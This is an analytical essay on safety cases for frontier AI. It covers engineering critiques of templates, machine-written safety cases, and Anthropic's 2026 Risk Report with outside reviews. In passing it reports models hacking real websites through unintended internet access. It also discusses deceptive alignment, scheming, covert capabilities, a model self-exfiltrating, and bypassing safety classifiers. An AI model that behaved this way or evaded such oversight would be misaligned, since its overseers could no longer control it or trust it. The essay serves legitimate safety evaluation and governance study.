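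Writing the argument down would also have exposed a larger problem. The template defines an inability argument as one that holds "even absent any safeguards", but its branch on novel attacks relies on monitoring the model and taking it offline, which are safeguards. That branch is therefore not an inability argument, and the main claim depends on that branch.

### Timing and hazards

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers assemble the justification after development. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes do not crash in tests. The template fits their description of AI practice, since its evidence on conventional attacks comes from tests of a finished model and its stated focus is deployment decisions.

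How much this matters depends on the argument. A model that really cannot find vulnerabilities is harmless in that respect, even if its developer trained it carelessly. Another reason for late evidence, according to Lee and colleagues, is that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, whereas engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it.

Even so, a developer who has already paid for the training will be under pressure to release the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on. A developer could reduce this temptation with little effort by fixing the tasks and thresholds before training. The criticism is much stronger for models too capable for an inability argument, because their safety depends on how the developer trained and safeguarded them.

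The third complaint is that this literature pays too little attention to hazards across a system's life. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then record the risk that remains so that a responsible person can decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues sketch this for a model that has learned about CBRN weapons from its training data:

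1. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information, because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to avoid harmful answers, but this works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall safety rules and reason about them before answering.
4. Someone decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

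The template has no such sequence for cyber risk. It focuses on whether the dangerous ability is present, not on what the developer did to keep it out. It provides for monitoring and revision after release only to deal with novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues credit the literature with rigorous testing methods, but worry that this approach could become what Haddon-Cave called paper safety.

Neither the people who wrote the template nor the AI Security Institute appears to have published a reply. An earlier text by the Institute, from February 2025, partly answers the complaint about timing. It describes an evolving safety case that a developer could work on throughout development. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank, for example, could consult it first. This is close to what the critics want, but the text only describes what a developer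 could do, and the template includes no such stage.

### The critics' own diagram

Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN argument to illustrate their approach. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They support this goal by addressing two hazardous events: CBRN-related output, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, they claim that there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This improves on the template because it gives developers a place to record decisions about training.

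Lower down, the diagram has the weakness Habli and Kelly criticised. One goal is that additional training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how it actually reaches its answers. The evidence directly below is a placeholder for results showing an "X%" increase. The controls are supposed to be sufficient, but no value of X shows this without an argument for how much faithfulness is enough. The template paper also states that evidence in GSN consists of references to data or results, not claims. But one of its evidence boxes contains the claim that a technique "further mitigates many shot jailbreaking", an attack that uses many examples to get past a model's safeguards.

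The diagram does not depict a particular model's safety case either. In Feakins and colleagues' figure, the system's name, the catastrophe and the context are blanks in curly brackets, and the user must choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment. The evidence comes from separate research projects on topics such as filtering training data and blocking jailbreaks. Each project may show that a technique worked on the models it tested, but together they do not show that any one model received all these techniques, or that the techniques work in combination.

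Feakins and colleagues report in their text that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The diagram rightly uses the placeholder "X%" instead, because readers could mistake the real figures for results for whichever model a developer named at the top.

The paper presents the diagram as an illustration and explains in an appendix that its unfilled elements need concrete content. But it goes too far in saying that the diagram's arguments form "a structured, auditable trail of the steps taken", because nobody has taken these steps for an actual system yet.

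### Safety cases written by language models

Language models can fill in a template quickly. Lee and colleagues, who use "safety case" to mean a documented argument, envisage a software "builder" that imports the results of risk assessments and tests and updates the safety case automatically after each change. Such a tool could keep the document up to date, but the document could then change every week without any engineer reconsidering the reasoning.

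Researchers often judge machine-written safety cases by how closely they resemble human ones. In an early experiment with GPT-4, Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, reported moderate accuracy and high similarity in meaning to the reference cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared the links between boxes as well as the text. They used seven human-written references and 217 cases that models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family had generated for two earlier projects.

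The earlier projects had published only the text of the generated boxes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the links. They then paired generated boxes with human-written ones to maximize total similarity, and checked whether the paired boxes had the same links.

| Measure | 32 generated cases, 2 references | 185 generated cases, 5 references |
|---|---|---|
| Average text similarity | 0.042 | 0.105 |
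| Share of human-written boxes with a partner | 99% | 75% |
| Agreement on links (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the language models captured content more reliably than structure. The numbers only weakly support this, because the formula for pairing boxes sets no minimum similarity. Two boxes with almost nothing in common can be paired, so the share of human-written boxes that are paired depends mainly on how many boxes the language model wrote. In the smaller set, the generated cases averaged 16 boxes and the human-written references 11.5, so nearly every human-written box would be paired. In the larger set, the averages were 17 and 24, so about 71% would be paired, close to the reported 75%. Bad pairings would also lower the scores for links, so the study may have overrated how well the models captured content and underrated how well they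 captured structure.

Even with a better measure of similarity, we would learn little about the reasoning. A language model that reproduced the Nimrod safety case box for box would have scored perfectly, even though the case included a fire suppression system that didn't exist. One that spotted the danger from the hot duct and rebuilt the argument around it would have scored lower. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones would probably match the references better, but this problem would remain.

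The reasoning may also come from the people who prepare the input. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang first wrote a safety case by hand for the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts how obstacles will move. They listed five functions, considered how each could go wrong, and set four safety goals, such as preventing rear-end collisions. They then used 16 intermediate products of this work, including the safety requirements, to have a language model recreate the case. People had done much of the hazard analysis before the model wrote anything. The researchers relied on public code and papers and lacked the driving data to analyse how changes would affect safety, so their case did not represent Baidu's own reasoning either.

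*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a set of sceptical slides, compares language models' output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which differs from lying because the speaker does not care whether it is true. One example is an AI-generated search summary about safety cases, apparently for electronic systems, that included advice on masks, gloves and full body suits. Any engineer would catch that mistake, but a single false statement about the system in a fluent argument is much harder to catch, and newer models are more likely to produce such errors.

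An engineer who checks each step of a machine-written argument against the system, and accepts the argument, can adopt its reasoning as their own. That reasoning is then as much a safety case in Habli and Kelly's sense as if the engineer had drafted it by hand. If nobody does this, the developer has a diagram and a report that don't represent any engineer's reasoning.

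## A safety document for a real AI model

A developer making a safety argument about its own model has to fill in a template's blanks with facts. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team had already written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. When it turned to current models, it had to establish exactly which security measures and evidence it had, and this changed its focus "quite dramatically".

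Anthropic now publishes its arguments in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and describes the situation on 15 July. It covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The misalignment part focuses on Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable system known only as Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

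### The argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. Honest mistakes do not count. The document's main claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment is low.

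To support it, Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so testers should notice it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for them to miss. The risk from each is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

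Eight numbered claims cover these factors and the remaining gaps. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through them one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests, which a covert model might recognise |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophes count |
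| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, though an outsider cannot easily judge several of the steps |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the support is mostly Anthropic's experience |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical, especially about a model copying itself out of the company |
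| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Disagrees, because ruling out eight listed pathways does not rule out others |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The overall risk therefore cannot be below low |

The objection to claim 6 is strong. Anthropic has to estimate the last factor for a world where pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. Monitoring has already failed once in that world. Suppose a developer puts the probability of such misalignment at 1% and expects safeguards to prevent 70% of the harm (both numbers are invented). The risk is then 0.3% of the full harm. If safeguards that missed the misalignment would prevent only 10% of the harm, the risk triples to 0.9%.

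Claim 1 is an inability argument like the one in the cyber template. In tests, the models appeared bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The eight claims therefore provide less protection than eight independent ones would.

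Claim 5 requires Anthropic to notice misbehaviour, and its record on this is mixed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The eight claims together imply that the risk is "very low", but Anthropic rates it "low" because of its increased uncertainty. In the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed this change to recent incidents. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on a decision about how far to trust the numbered argument, and that decision isn't part of the argument. A reader who studied only the eight claims would therefore think Anthropic was more confident than it is.

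### Capability tests and outside review

The second part of the report is about models that speed up AI research. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. But on a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that a difference of a few points on the substitution test means little.

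Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This is a serious problem for any argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities. Once models reach the top of a test, a new model gets the same score whether it is slightly better or much better than the last one.

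METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part with access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR thus reached the same conclusion about the risk but disagreed about a fact used to reach it. In Habli and Kelly's sense, they may have had different safety cases, and METR's agreement is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than for its argument.

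METR had been harsher about the previous report, published in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that had a small sample and coarse questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

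METR published the later review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the August report describes. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. These are fairly good terms for a reviewer. The public still has to take METR's word for the private evidence, and the review covers only one part of the report.

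### The classifiers that were not running

Anthropic's argument about weapons depends more on safeguards. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged them below its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

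The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic wrote that it ran classifiers in real time, used more powerful ones offline to find attempts to evade them, and gave some users unrestricted access.

The August report disclosed a large gap in this coverage. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers*, reported for The Next Web that the bioweapon classifiers had not screened the conversations of contractors who gave feedback for training. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. The contractors were a narrower group than the public, but 50,000 is still a lot of people to trust without a filter.

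Anthropic published its February report in the middle of this period. The report was supposed to assess risk based on the models' capabilities and the measures in place, but one measure was not fully in place. In August the company downgraded its February verdict.

If the February report's writers did not know about the gap, they made an honest mistake, like the one about the fire suppression system in the Nimrod's paperwork. To catch it, someone had to compare a list of where people used the models with a list of where the classifiers ran.

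More demanding tests of the classifiers could have missed the gap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the classifiers, which the company compared with bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for successful attacks. Such work measures how hard the classifiers are to fool, which is irrelevant when a conversation is not run through any classifier.

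### Was this the reasoning behind the release?

Anthropic wrote the August report after it had made Fable 5 generally available, so it cannot have based the release decision on the report. The system card is closer to being the document behind that decision. The report is better understood as a periodic review of models already in use, which has the advantage that Anthropic could include mistakes that came to light after release.

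The document is less informative about the decision on Model 2. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model, but Mowshowitz had to guess why. The model might be too specialised for customers or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to speed up its competitors. Only the danger is a safety reason, and if that was why, the document leaves out the most important part of the reasoning. The decision is little evidence of caution if the reason was commercial.

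Outsiders also cannot check some of the training evidence for claim 3, which incidents Anthropic left out, what evidence the redactions cover, or whether the people who approved internal use relied on these arguments. Anthropic included Claude's review of the misalignment argument. Claude raised the same concern as Mowshowitz, that developers who know what they will measure may end up improving the measured results. But a favourable review by the model under suspicion is weak evidence, because a misaligned model would have a motive to approve.

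Dated records from before a release are more useful here. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains some for an OpenAI model. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the separate classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. This shows that an outside finding changed the safeguards before release, though it doesn't establish why OpenAI decided to release the model.

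### Safety case or risk report

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a requirement for a risk report in February, and the report remains a central part of version 3.4, the July edition. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, the change moved emphasis from yes-or-no capability thresholds to overall assessments of risk. In April Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of the reports. The trust had not requested a review of the August report by the time it came out.

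Google's rules are closer to the traditional model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) as forbidding broad deployment until an internal body has approved a documented safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is about an earlier stage, training. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to codify this, but requiring documentation before training continues would partly meet the York engineers' complaint that AI developers justify their models too late.

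Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had argued for the risk report in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). Such a report would compile the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk: incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and risks the company cannot rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review the report and its redactions.

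Greenblatt did not expect companies to write safety cases robust enough for the risks that worried him most. He thought trying to write them would put researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, the confirmation bias that Leveson described. Company pressure would make this worse, since a developer that could not write a good case would very likely carry on anyway. He also pointed out that experts disagree a lot about these risks, so they would learn more from the evidence than from one company's argument.

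Greenblatt considered an objection to his proposal: developers should bear the burden of proof, because they control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. On this view, the public may take "there's no compelling evidence for risks" as a reason for the company to go ahead, but "the AI companies can't argue for safety" as a reason to pause. Greenblatt agreed about the burden of proof, but he expected companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubted that pointing out the flaws would trigger strong action. He was willing to have a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

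The August report is roughly this combination, and it gives him some support. Besides making its argument, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. An author trying only to prove safety would have had little reason to mention either. But the format did not remove the bias. Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosures but complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged.

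One reader replied to Greenblatt that companies would probably tie safety cases to model releases, whereas a risk report can follow its own schedule. A separate schedule helps with internal models, which may be dangerous without being released, but it also means a report can arrive too late to affect a decision. Another reader doubted his suggested triggers, such as AI speeding up algorithmic progress by half, because companies could delay by arguing over the measurement.

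Another reply was that regulation would change the comparison. If someone actually evaluated safety cases, and a company with a doubtful one could not do all the research it wanted, it would have a strong reason to pay for the safety research its case lacked. This is probably the best argument for requiring a case, though it depends on an evaluator willing to refuse approval. Google's approving body is internal, so it has less incentive to refuse than a regulator would.

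### Keeping the argument current

An argument can also stop matching the system after release. METR noted that the February report's section on automated research applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover the much stronger Mythos Preview. A change of users matters too, and Anthropic acknowledged that making Fable 5 generally available opened new pathways to harm. And an argument about a sealed test environment does not cover the tools a model has through unintended internet access.

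In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a way to handle such changes. Engineers identify the main uncertainties in a safety case, monitor data about them during operation, analyse how the data affect confidence in the argument, and respond by changing the system or the argument. Update rules link a condition to an action. In one aircraft example, the safety argument assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If monitoring contradicts this, the rule removes the parts of the argument that depend on the assumption.

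A similar rule for the classifiers might look like this:

- **Assumption:** classifiers screen at least 99.9% of exchanges, apart from approved exemptions.
- **Measurement:** each day, divide the number of screened exchanges by the number that should have been screened.
- **Rule:** if the result is below 99.9%, suspend every claim that relies on the classifiers and assign an engineer to find the unscreened traffic.

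Suppose 20 million exchanges a day should have been screened, and the 400,000 from contractors were not. Coverage would be 98%, and the rule would apply on the first day instead of leaving the gap open for 11 months. This works only if the total comes from a source other than the classifiers' own logs, because coverage calculated from those logs would leave the contractors out of both the screened count and the total, and would come to 100%.

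Habli and colleagues from York widened the scope of the argument in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and makes the trade-offs explicit. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments so readers can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and matching effort to risk.

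An argument about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities is therefore one part of a safety case for a whole system in a particular setting. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise patients' records would also have to consider how doctors check the summaries and what happens when one is wrong. Anthropic cannot do that for every customer, but it could for its own operations, where the system includes the contractors who help train the models and the software that connects them.
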